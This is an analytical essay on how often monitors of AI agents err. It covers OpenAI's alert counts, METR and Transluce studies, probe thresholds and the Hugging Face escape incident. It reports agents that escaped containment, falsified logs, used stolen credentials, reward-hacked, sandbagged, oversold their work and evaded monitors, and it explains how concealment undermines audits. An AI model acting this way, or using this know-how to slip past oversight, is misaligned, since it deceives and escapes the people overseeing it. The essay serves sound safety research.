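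OpenAI said in March that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of a broader class of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring before 21 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

### About 1,000 alerts, none at the highest level

Over five months the monitor examined tens of millions of sessions. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them during deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. Taking 10 million as a deliberately low figure for the number of sessions gives

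alert rate = 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000

With 50 million sessions, the rate would be 1 in 50,000. Whatever the number of sessions, the monitor raised about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to read every one even if most were false.

Even if all 1,000 alerts were false, the false-positive rate at this level was only about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate assumed for the imaginary monitor in the first section. But a monitor that never raised an alert would have a false-positive rate of zero, so a low alert rate doesn't show that a monitor is good. If OpenAI published how many deliberate tests its staff ran and how many set off an alert, readers could estimate the detection rate for the kind of misconduct tested.

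Statisticians interpret a count of zero with the rule of three. Suppose every session has the same small probability p of producing a top-level alert, independently of the others. The probability of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p is the value at which a count of zero would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 10 million sessions, the limit is 3 in 10 million, or about 1 in 3.3 million. OpenAI's count of zero therefore rules out a rate of 1 in 100,000, which would have produced about 100 top-level alerts. A rate of 1 in 5 million is still possible, because it would have a 14% chance of producing no such alerts in 10 million sessions. At that rate, about 20 would be expected in 100 million sessions.

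This is an upper limit on alerts. The upper limit on misconduct is higher and equals the limit on alerts divided by the detection rate, which here means the share of serious cases that the monitor would detect and rate at the highest level.

| Detection rate for serious cases | Upper limit per 10 million sessions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |

In March, OpenAI offered one piece of evidence about detection. Its monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently, as well as behaviour they had not reported. One reader objected that this was a low bar because it didn't test the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported 30 cases and the monitor had caught them all, it could still miss up to 10% of similar cases, by the rule of three. The cases that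 employees notice are probably also easier to detect.

The rule also assumes that later sessions resemble the earlier ones. OpenAI's agents were running on newer models by October, so a clean record in March is only indirect evidence about the later agents. A count of zero also depends on where OpenAI sets the threshold for P0, its highest level. In October it reported on two agents whose behaviour it could not explain, and it had rated neither case P0.

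### Four layers and a random sample

The system that OpenAI described in October had four automated layers, numbered from 0 to 3, with people at the end. Layer 0 consists of activation probes. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and b is a constant. Developers choose the weights so that sessions with known misconduct score high and harmless ones score low. Running a probe takes very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations.

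Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the session, much like the monitor described in March. Layer 2 is an investigating agent, which can in principle gather information beyond what it receives. Layer 3 is a further automated investigation, and people respond to the cases that remain. This reserves the checks that take the most work for a small number of sessions. The table applies the arrangement to 10 million sessions, 100 of which involve misbehavior, using invented error rates.

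| Layer | Guilty sessions it passes on | Innocent sessions it passes on | Guilty left | Innocent left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 86 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 90% | 2% | 77 | 20 |
| 3 | 95% | 10% | 73 | 2 |

People would receive 75 cases, nearly all of them real, but the layers would have dropped 27 of the 100 guilty sessions. In practice, the layers would probably do worse, because the calculation assumes their mistakes are unrelated.

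Normally, nobody would know how many guilty sessions Layer 0 fails to flag. OpenAI therefore also passes on a random sample of unflagged sessions, reportedly 5% of them. Each sampled session represents twenty, so multiplying the number of guilty sessions found in the sample by twenty gives an estimate of how many Layer 0 missed.

Suppose Layer 0 flags 100,000 of 10 million sessions, and later checks confirm 800 cases of a fairly common kind of misconduct among them. The sample contains 495,000 of the other sessions, or 5%, and the same checks confirm ten cases in it. Layer 0 therefore missed about 200 cases and caught 800 of about 1,000, a detection rate of 80%. Because this estimate rests on only ten cases, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 370, which puts the detection rate between 68% and 89%.

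False alarms can greatly inflate the estimate of missed cases. With the table's error rate of 1%, Layer 1 would flag about 4,950 innocent sessions in the sample. If all of these were counted as missed cases, the estimate of sessions missed by Layer 0 would be about 99,000 instead of 200. The flags in the sample therefore need careful checking, even though nearly all of them will be false.

The sample is also much less useful for very rare misconduct. In the table, Layer 0 missed five guilty sessions, and a 5% sample would most likely contain none of them. By the rule of three, a sample with no guilty sessions is compatible with as many as 60 missed ones, so OpenAI could not tell whether Layer 0 had caught 95% of the guilty sessions or only about 60%. A session that the later layers also miss would go undetected at any sample size.

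OpenAI also tests the system by running the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and having people look for ways to defeat the monitoring. Recorded incidents have known answers, but they include only misconduct that somebody noticed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, treats monitoring as one of three approaches, alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing, which puts a model under pressure in order to expose bad behaviour. Fixed tests make it easy to count failures, though a model may detect that it is being tested. Monitoring covers real work, but nobody knows in advance which sessions contain misconduct.

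### What a flag means

OpenAI also monitors customers' agents. Its guide for developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, says that a flag should be reviewed but "does not establish" that the user violated a policy or that the agent disobeyed instructions. The guide warns that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and it tells customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

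When monitoring stops a conversation, the customer should halt further actions, keep the records, and ask the person responsible to compare what the agent did with what it was meant to do. The alert gives at most a category of concern, so the person checking it needs to know what the user wanted, and OpenAI may not know that.

As with SAVE, a flag that is officially a prompt for review can have consequences before anyone reviews it. OpenAI's system can stop a customer's conversation automatically, and there is no general way to resume it. A false alarm usually just interrupts some work, which is far less serious than losing the right to vote. Waiting for a person to confirm each flag would prevent many of these interruptions but give a misbehaving agent more time. Even the automatic system reviews actions asynchronously, so a harmful action may already be complete when the system intervenes.

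### Overeager agents or scheming agents?

Reviewers can often establish what an agent did, but its motive is much harder to determine. In March, OpenAI said its agents were too eager to get around restrictions when pursuing a user's goal, especially if the request inadvertently encouraged this. The company said it had seen no evidence of motives beyond the original task, such as self-preservation or scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda.

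In the most contested example, an automated process kept asking a model for the time. After hundreds of identical requests, the model began telling the supposed user to delete files and ignore earlier instructions. These messages resembled prompt injection, text meant to make a language model follow an outsider's commands. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to "extreme confusion" and did not consider it a serious attempt at manipulation.

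One reader thought the model was acting like an angry character trying to stop the requests. Another suggested that the model had correctly worked out that the "user" was a simpler machine and was trying to disable that machine. An OpenAI researcher who works on the monitoring replied that deleting those files would not obviously have stopped the loop, and that the text looked more like repeated training material about prompt injection. The second reader described an unlikely setup in which the deletion could have worked.

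The researcher's argument is reasonable, since a purposeful act should have some chance of achieving its purpose. But the researcher also mentioned a case in which an agent seemed to be trying to inject instructions into its own input, which could more plausibly have ended a repetitive process. Like the late votes in Bolivia, the behavior is a real anomaly with a disputed cause, and the transcript alone isn't enough to determine whether the model was confused or trying to escape.

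Another reader objected that the company's claim about motives was inconsistent with its own examples. The researcher conceded that the wording could have been better and said the main point was that the agents' goals seemed myopic. Under this narrower claim, an agent may have a goal other than the user's, such as ending a tedious exchange, but shows no sign of pursuing goals beyond the session.

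The absence of visible scheming is hard to interpret because a successful schemer would leave an innocent-looking transcript. In a 2025 study, for example, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained a model called o3 to read and apply rules against covert action, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But the training also made the model more aware that it was being tested, and this awareness reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

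The OpenAI researcher argued that current models seem unable to control their chain of thought, so a monitor that reads it should notice when a model is considering how to evade detection. If that is right, the clean record is evidence against scheming, though that evidence would weaken if models learned to hide their reasoning.

Readers also asked why anyone should trust a model to monitor copies of itself, and one suggested that the monitor would not report a copy that began to scheme. The researcher agreed that OpenAI needed to watch for collusion and measure it, but thought the most powerful models should be the main monitors for now. The most common misbehaviour was an excessive focus on finishing the task, or appearing to finish it, and a monitor has no obvious reason to hide that. OpenAI also checked each session several times with different monitors, including older models.

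Extra monitors help only as far as they make different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 10% of the sessions in which an agent misbehaved, together they will miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same sessions. One reader pointed out that a smaller, cheaper model from the same family might miss the same sessions as the larger one, because companies train such models on the outputs of larger ones and may pass on their faults.

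### The alarm that never sounded

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a security incident had occurred during a model evaluation. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the European think tank cep, reports that an unreleased model escaped the container meant to isolate it, reached the internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm because it was not running where the agents misbehaved.

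In its later technical report, OpenAI concluded that its production safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This suggests that the company's monitors could recognise the misconduct, but that it had not used them where the misconduct occurred. However, an incident is easier to recognise afterwards, when investigators already know which sessions to examine. cep similarly argues that detecting misconduct in one session is different from raising useful alerts across millions.

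The strength of that objection depends on how many other alerts there would have been. At March's rate of about seven moderate alerts a day, staff would have had a good chance of noticing one more. Evaluations may produce many more alerts, because some deliberately invite behaviour that would be alarming in ordinary work. METR has also studied the incident's logs, as the next section describes.

The incident also shows the limits of a count of zero, because the rule of three does not cover sessions that nobody monitored, and those may be the riskiest. OpenAI later said that it had paused one kind of training for new models for two weeks. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*.

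### Deciding what to publish

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, its term for models acting against what their developers or users intend. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out which examples the company will report, how it will decide on disclosure and what each report will include. The company released six reports at the same time, covering unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

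The October report on two agents shows that such a disclosure can add possible explanations to a count of alerts. The agents had been doing ordinary engineering work, and OpenAI wanted to know whether they had failed to understand why monitoring matters or had a specific tendency to evade it. It admitted that "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior". Zorz reports that the company planned to compare the agents in paired tests, examine their activations, and restart them from the same point to see how they would continue. The behaviour would look more like a tendency than a fluke if an agent repeated it in 90 of 100 restarts rather than in only one.

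OpenAI has good reasons to publish. Its researcher said in March that other companies appeared to be doing worse on monitoring, and hoped disclosure would help make such monitoring an industry norm. Publishing also lets outsiders challenge the company's interpretation, as readers did with the transcript about the time. And candour can make a company look trustworthy or its models look powerful. In *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, Newton (2026) calls AI companies "lousy messengers" on safety but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them.

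OpenAI also has reasons to stay silent. A report can alarm customers, regulators and investors, and future models may learn from a detailed one how the monitoring works. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July, which the company described as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing. OpenAI denied that its new safety measures were damage control. Disclosure is less risky when competitors also disclose incidents, and Anthropic said in July that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

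cep argues that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the European Union's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. If so, the public may depend on voluntary reports to learn about such incidents.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi welcomed OpenAI's disclosure of problems with an unreleased model that the company had withdrawn from internal use for more testing. But he warned that a developer who keeps patching individual problems without finding their cause is "sitting on a time bomb".

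OpenAI runs the agents, operates the monitors and decides which cases to publish, so a false alarm damages OpenAI itself. OpenAI has more reason than a losing candidate to check before going public, but also more reason to accept a harmless explanation when the evidence is ambiguous. Its six reports can't show how common misalignment was, because the company chose the cases. To judge that, readers would also need to know how many cases it investigated and left out.

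## How often monitors of AI agents are wrong

OpenAI's alert counts don't show how many alerts were false or how much misconduct its monitors missed. Other researchers have measured both kinds of error on sessions already known to contain misbehaviour or to be harmless. In these tests, the best language models catch most misbehaviour while flagging 5% of harmless sessions. But if severe misbehaviour were as common as one study found in public coding sessions, about three-quarters of their flags would be false. Activation probes that score every step of a session have an additional problem, because each step is another chance for a false alarm.

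### Language models that read session logs

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 sessions in which 21 models worked on software and research tasks. METR wanted to detect two kinds of misbehaviour that can spoil a test of a model's abilities. One is reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score, for example by tampering with the program that grades the work. The other is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

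METR found 103 natural cases of reward hacking by looking for odd scores and suspicious words, and people reviewed every one. It found no severe cases of natural sandbagging, so staff created some by instructing a model to underperform, then having a second model remove any mention of the instruction from the first model's reasoning. Reviewers also confirmed that 1,014 other sessions were harmless.

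Each monitor was a language model that read a session in pieces and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. METR estimated that its staff could cope with a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

The political scientists Andy Hall and Dan Thompson repeated the test a year later in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). They used two models from METR's study (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to assess the logs. They kept METR's instructions nearly unchanged. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

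*AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary by OpenTools, gives more exact detection rates of 98% for reward hacking with GPT-5 as the monitor, and between 71% and 81% for sandbagging. These fit Hall and Thompson's description. METR's best monitor was also GPT-5, but METR reported 87% for reward hacking on the same dataset. The two studies may have used different selections of sessions, and METR warns that its estimates are noisy because it had so few natural cases. A difference of a few points between monitors is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

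OpenTools also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. By Bayes' rule, a monitor with 98% detection and a 5% false-positive rate would produce this ratio if about 3.3% of sessions contained misbehaviour. If only 1 in 1,000 did, the same monitor would raise about 51 false alarms for each real catch. More generally, Hall and Thompson say that the harder they tried to catch every real case, the more false alarms they had to sift through.

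The monitors missed some cheating that was not subtle. In one of METR's sessions, an agent had to make a program run faster. It replaced the computer's clock with one that ran a thousand times too slowly, so that the program would seem fast. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the session a suspicion score of 0 and described the agent's work as valid optimisation. By contrast, when OpenAI's o3 model rewrote a grading function so that it would always pass, and explained this in its reasoning, every model that Hall and Thompson tested recognised the cheating.

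The results for sandbagging are probably too optimistic, because METR's artificial sandbaggers often stated their plans openly, and a model that sandbagged on its own initiative might not. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from the monitors, detection of sandbagging became noticeably worse, while detection of reward hacking hardly changed. Reward hacking is usually visible in the agent's code, but sandbagging leaves only a poor result, which looks like honest failure. METR advises against relying on transcript monitoring to catch a model that sandbags on its own initiative.

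### AI readers in the Hugging Face investigation

METR soon had to rely on AI readers for a real case, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which the news site Semafor compares to 10,000 novels, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the attacking agents had posted on a shared message board.

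The investigators had AI agents read this material, using about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. That works out to at most about $300 per transcript on average. Ordinary sessions are much shorter and would cost far less to read, but a developer with tens of millions of sessions can't examine them all in this depth.

The AI readers tended to be too lenient. In their report, which Hall and Thompson quote, the investigators warned that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. Semafor describes a case in which an attacking agent had used stolen credentials. One AI reader did not clearly identify this as malicious, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. The second opinion made the analysis worse because both readers made the same kind of mistake.

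Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models that had carried out the attack. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Cotra told Axios that the investigators did not believe the model had deceived them, but had no way to confirm this.

The investigators adjusted for some of these weaknesses. They merged two categories, attempts to trick the automated scorer and attempts to tamper with logs, because their AI classifier was especially bad at telling them apart. They could do less about falsified logs. Attacking agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, so even a perfect reader would sometimes have been working from a false record.

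### A base rate from real coding sessions

METR warns that the frequency of misbehaviour in its dataset is not a meaningful base rate, because its staff searched for bad sessions and created many themselves. Sessions in which people used agents for ordinary work are a better source. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined about 8,600 such sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset of coding sessions, and the rest came from Transluce's staff.

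Zhang measured overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means giving the user a falsely positive picture of the work, for instance by reporting that tests passed when the agent never ran them. Monitor evasion means weakening a check or review without permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use.

| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
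|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The rate of around 2% for each behaviour in the study's summary applies only to SWE-chat. Across both sets of sessions, the rate was about 1.1% for each. Because the rates differed between the two sets, a base rate measured on someone else's agents may not apply to one's own.

The next table applies METR's figures for reward hacking (87% detection and 5% false positives) to 100,000 sessions at three of these rates. A monitor for overselling or evasion could be better or worse, so the results are only illustrative.

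| Base rate | Real cases flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% (evasion, SWE-chat) | 1,653 | 4,905 | 25% |
| 1.1% (either behaviour, all sessions) | 957 | 4,945 | 16% |
| 0.1% (overselling, Transluce) | 87 | 4,995 | 1.7% |

Even at the highest rate, three flags in four are false. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.7% without any loss of detection. METR's monitors can't easily be tuned that finely, because they rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, so moving the threshold within that range would change few results.

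The base rates are uncertain too, because they come from an AI judge, Claude Opus 5, whose own mistakes affect the count. If b is the true base rate, d the judge's detection rate and f its false-positive rate, then

share of sessions flagged = b × d + (1 − b) × f

and therefore

b = (share flagged − f) ÷ (d − f)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of severe cases and wrongly marks 1% of the other sessions as severe. A flagged share of 1.9% would then mean a true rate of about 1%. If the judge wrongly marked 1.9%, there might be no severe cases at all. That extreme is unlikely, because Transluce worked hard to avoid false positives. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* explains that people checked samples of the severe verdicts while developing the judge's instructions, and had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe verdict and decide whether it should stand.

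The same formula supports Hall and Thompson's view that AI auditors are not yet good enough where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Such an estimate can be accurate even when individual flags are wrong, as long as the error rates are known precisely. In the first row of the table, the monitor flags 6.56% of all sessions, and the formula correctly gives a base rate of 1.9%. An analyst who thought the false-positive rate was 4% would get 3.1%, and one who thought it was 6% would get 0.7%.

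### How a probe's score becomes an alarm

An activation probe, described in the previous section, turns a model's internal activations into a score. To get an alarm, the developer has to choose a threshold and flag everything above it. A low threshold catches more misconduct but also flags more harmless cases. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states the choice as a problem with a fixed false-alarm budget:

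choose the threshold t with the highest detection rate, provided that the false-positive rate at t is within the budget

For example, if the developer accepts false alarms on 5% of 1,000 harmless test cases, it could set the threshold so that only the 50 highest-scoring harmless cases exceed it. The detection rate is then the share of guilty cases that exceed the threshold.

Researchers usually report a different number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen guilty case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless monitor and 1 for a perfect one.

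AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no developer would use. Two hypothetical monitors illustrate the problem. Monitor A gives its highest scores to an unusual 8% of innocent cases and ranks every guilty case just below those and above the other 92%. Monitor B gives 80% of guilty cases higher scores than any innocent case, but scores the other 20% at random.

| | AUROC | Guilty cases caught at 5% false positives |
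|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.92 | 0% |
| Monitor B | 0.90 | 81% |

Monitor A has the better AUROC but catches no guilty cases at this budget, because false alarms use up the whole 5% before the threshold is low enough to flag one.

Gao found almost exactly this in a real test. The agent, a small Qwen model, had just read a document containing planted malicious instructions, and the probe was used to predict whether the agent would follow them. One version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold Gao had fixed in advance for a 5% budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. The test was small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set beforehand. Monitors that combined activations and text did better on two other tasks, with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but at the 5% setting they caught only 64% and 72% of the cases.

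Thresholds also have to keep false alarms within the budget on new cases. In the test with planted instructions, thresholds intended to flag at most 10% of harmless cases flagged between 18.7% and 20% of them. Gao calculated that such a large overshoot was very unlikely to be due to chance, so the new cases probably differed from those used to set the thresholds.

Showing that a monitor meets a strict false-positive budget requires many harmless test cases. If a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases, none of them exceeds it, so by the rule of three the true false-positive rate is below about 3 ÷ m, with 95% confidence. A 5% budget requires 59 harmless cases by the exact formula. One of Gao's tests had only 23, so no threshold met the requirement, and Gao reported that the monitor could not be used at that budget. A 0.1% budget requires about 3,000 cases,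 roughly three times the number of METR's reviewed harmless sessions.

### False alarms per call and per session

A false-positive rate of 5% can mean that a monitor flags 5% of harmless sessions or 5% of harmless steps. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with each step in a session, as it does with each additional test on one election. If a monitor flags each harmless step independently 5% of the time, a harmless session of ten steps has a 40% chance of at least one false flag.

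In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) measured the effect in an experiment with two agents in a simulated workplace. The first held a secret, such as a password for deploying software, and was told never to share it. The second kept asking for it for up to 20 rounds, and sometimes the first gave in. Before each model call (a single request to the model that ends in a reply or an action), a probe read the first agent's activations to predict whether that call would reveal the secret.

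Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in control sessions, where nobody asked for the secret. In new sessions with the Qwen3-32B model, the probe caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret, or 82%. It also flagged 5.5% of calls in sessions where the agent never gave in. Of all the calls it flagged, 24% were real leaks. About 2% of calls in this experiment leaked the secret. If 1 call in 10,000 did, about 0.15% of flagged calls would be real leaks.

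Sessions in which the agent obeyed its orders had a median of 23 scored calls. If flags were independent, about 69% of these sessions would have had at least one. Only 59% did, because flags tended to cluster within sessions. A developer who stopped the agent at its first flag would therefore have interrupted more than half of the sessions in which it obeyed.

Raghav then tried a threshold strict enough to flag only about one in twenty of these obedient sessions, and the probe caught 10 of the 38 leaks. When Raghav chose the threshold on the sessions used to train the probe, the probe flagged 29% of obedient sessions in the test, another case in which a limit on false alarms did not hold on new data.

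A looser threshold can still be useful if a flag only sends one call for review, but the reviewer needs new information. Raghav added a second detector, which read the text the agent had received, and stopped the agent only if both raised a flag. At the strict setting, the best pair caught 9 leaks, one fewer than the probe alone.

The probe was also poor at distinguishing forbidden disclosures from permitted ones. When the agent shared the secret just after reading it, the probe flagged at least 97% of both kinds. It seems to have detected mainly that the agent was about to share something. As in the election cases, the indicator detected a real event that was not necessarily misconduct.

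Reading activations may not have been essential either. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on the same labelled calls, had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with the probe's 0.98. A commercial language-model monitor without such training caught only 10 of the 38 leaks at a similar rate of false flags. Most of the probe's advantage over that monitor therefore came from training on examples of the same kind of misconduct, and developers won't have examples of a kind nobody has seen before.

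### Cited evidence and ranked alarms

Since better thresholds can't remove most false alarms, some researchers have tried to make them easier to review. One approach requires the monitor to cite specific evidence for its judgement. A reviewer can check a claim about a particular line in a minute, but must read the whole session if given only a score. Requiring evidence also makes unfounded accusations easier to spot, which matters because AI auditors trained by trial and error can learn to manufacture alarming findings (Rosu and Wang, 2026, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*).

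In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a tool that organises the evidence before a monitor reads it. A program that uses no language model splits a session into small pieces and records where each came from. It groups the pieces into units, each containing a user's request, the agent's actions and its response, and sorts the units by task. The monitor then looks for important decisions that the user should check, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up, and cites the pieces that support each finding.

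Sun and colleagues tested eight language models as monitors on real coding sessions in which users had later objected to something the agent did. The models did not see the objections. With the tool, seven of the eight improved on all three scores for finding the decision and its evidence. The eighth improved on one score and got slightly worse on the other two. The gains were mostly modest, and no model scored above 0.61 on any of the three. Cited evidence should make each false alarm quicker to dismiss, but the test does not establish that it makes false alarms rarer, because the scores don't measure how often monitors flag harmless sessions.

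Another approach changes only the order in which people review the alarms. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 510 alarms from three existing safety monitors in four test settings. Depending on the setting, between 39% and 58% of the alarms were false. False and genuine alarms had similar monitor scores, so the scores didn't help to separate them.

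Labelling hundreds of alarms by hand is slow, but a developer can easily collect some sessions known to be harmless. Yan and colleagues used 40 of these in each setting, along with many unlabelled alarms. The monitor had not flagged any of the known harmless sessions, so a system that simply learned to tell them apart from the alarms would copy the monitor's mistakes and treat false alarms, which are also harmless sessions, as real ones.

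Yan and colleagues therefore adjusted the harmless examples to look more like sessions the monitor would flag, and reduced the penalty for rating a plausible false alarm as safe. They trained several ranking models this way, then trained a single model to reproduce the order they agreed on, and refined that order using similarities between alarms. The table gives the number of false alarms among the first 27 and the first 104 of the 510 alarms, averaged over repeated runs where necessary. The row for random order shows the number expected by chance.

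| Order of review | False alarms in first 27 | False alarms in first 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13 | 49 |
| Monitor's own score | 12 | 50 |
| Best rival method | 17 | 54 |
| Yan and colleagues | 23 | 65 |

The monitor's own score was no better than chance at ranking false alarms first. The new ranking was much better. On a larger set of 4,054 alarms, it placed 94 false alarms in the top 5%, compared with 66 for the best alternative.

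Dismissing the top-ranked alarms unread would still be a mistake. Discarding the first 104 would have removed 39 of the 271 genuine alarms and raised precision only from 53% to 57%. Yan and colleagues say that people should stay in charge of the review and that a high rank does not guarantee that a session is safe.

### When the correct answer is disputed

All of these error rates assume that somebody knows which sessions were guilty. If some sessions labelled harmless are really guilty, a good monitor will look worse than it is, because its correct flags count as false alarms. Let e be the share of "harmless" sessions with the wrong label, f the true false-positive rate and d the detection rate. An evaluator will then measure

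apparent false-positive rate = (1 − e) × f + e × d

If 1% of the cases labeled benign are actually misconduct, a monitor that detects 90% of misconduct and has a true false-positive rate of 0.1% will appear to have a false-positive rate of about 1%. When misconduct is rare, monitors need very low false-positive rates, and evaluators can't verify those rates unless their labels have even lower error rates.

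METR's dataset has 1,014 harmless sessions that people reviewed and another 8,229 that METR presumes harmless. METR expects about 6% of the presumed labels to be wrong. A perfect monitor would flag the roughly 490 mislabeled sessions and would seem to have a false-positive rate of 6%. METR avoided this by testing its monitors only on reviewed sessions, which left a much smaller sample.

Review doesn't settle every case, though. When Sun and colleagues had people check the labels for their real coding sessions, the reviewers reached final agreement on 93 of 100. They had to agree on the decision in question, the evidence for it and its importance, a harder task than judging whether an agent misbehaved. Even so, if reviewers disagreed about 7% of ordinary sessions, there would be more than three times as many disputed cases as severe ones in SWE-chat.

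Some disputes are about definitions, and rereading the transcript won't resolve them. Transluce's instructions to its judge include a session in which an agent added a missing link to a website's menu. The agent listed the link as "verified working", although it couldn't see the page without logging in. It had written the code and knew the update had gone through, so it had good reason to think the link was there. The instructions count this as overselling, but not as severe, and label it a "tough call" that could get different verdicts if judged repeatedly. They also count a false claim that the agent corrects a few messages later. In both cases, a stricter or more lenient rule would be defensible and would change the measured rate, much as Mebane's broad definition of "frauds" affected his estimates.

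When some cases are unresolved, a report can give precision as a range, like the one for flagged voters in Denton County, Texas. If reviewers of 100 flagged sessions find misconduct in 25, find none in 60 and can't agree on 15, precision is between 25% and 40%.

Such a range doesn't cover misconduct that nobody noticed. METR found its natural cases of reward hacking mainly through unusual scores and suspicious words, so cheating that produced neither is probably missing from the test or labelled harmless. A monitor that misses the same sessions as the people who labelled the data could still have a measured detection rate of 100%.

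## Hiding from a monitor, triggering it and inflating its findings

The tests in the previous section assume that a monitor's errors are accidental. Outside a test, some people benefit from those errors, and an AI agent may too. A monitored agent or official can hide misconduct, an outsider can trigger false alarms, and the monitor's operator can overstate or understate its findings. Error rates measured beforehand may then no longer hold.

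### Becker's condition and erasable evidence

The standard theory of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, who assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from whatever else they could do. For someone who cares only about the average result, punishment deters when

p × f > g

where p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment and g is the gain. A 1% chance of losing 2,000 should deter a person from taking 10, because the average loss is 20. Catching offenders is expensive, so the cheapest policy on paper is to catch very few and punish them very heavily. Becker thought this might explain the combination of harsh sentences and rare convictions in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He also saw limits to it, since judges and juries may be unwilling to convict, and offenders who like risk respond less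 to the size of a punishment than to the chance of receiving it.

In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) apply this reasoning to developers who audit a random selection of their agents' sessions. A developer can't fine an agent, but its training objective can deduct points for a violation. Fines are limited by what people own, while the developer can make this deduction as large as it likes. Rare audits with enormous penalties therefore look ideal for a company that runs far more sessions than it can examine.

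The weakness is that an audit depends on records the agent may be able to alter. If a is the chance of an audit and s is the chance that the evidence survives, the condition becomes

a × s × f > g

The table uses invented numbers: a gain of 10 points, a 1% chance of an audit and a penalty of 2,000 points.

| Chance that evidence survives | Average penalty | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
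| 100% | 20 | more than 1,000 |
| 50% | 10 | more than 2,000 |
| 10% | 2 | more than 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.2 | more than 100,000 |
| 0% | 0 | no penalty is enough |

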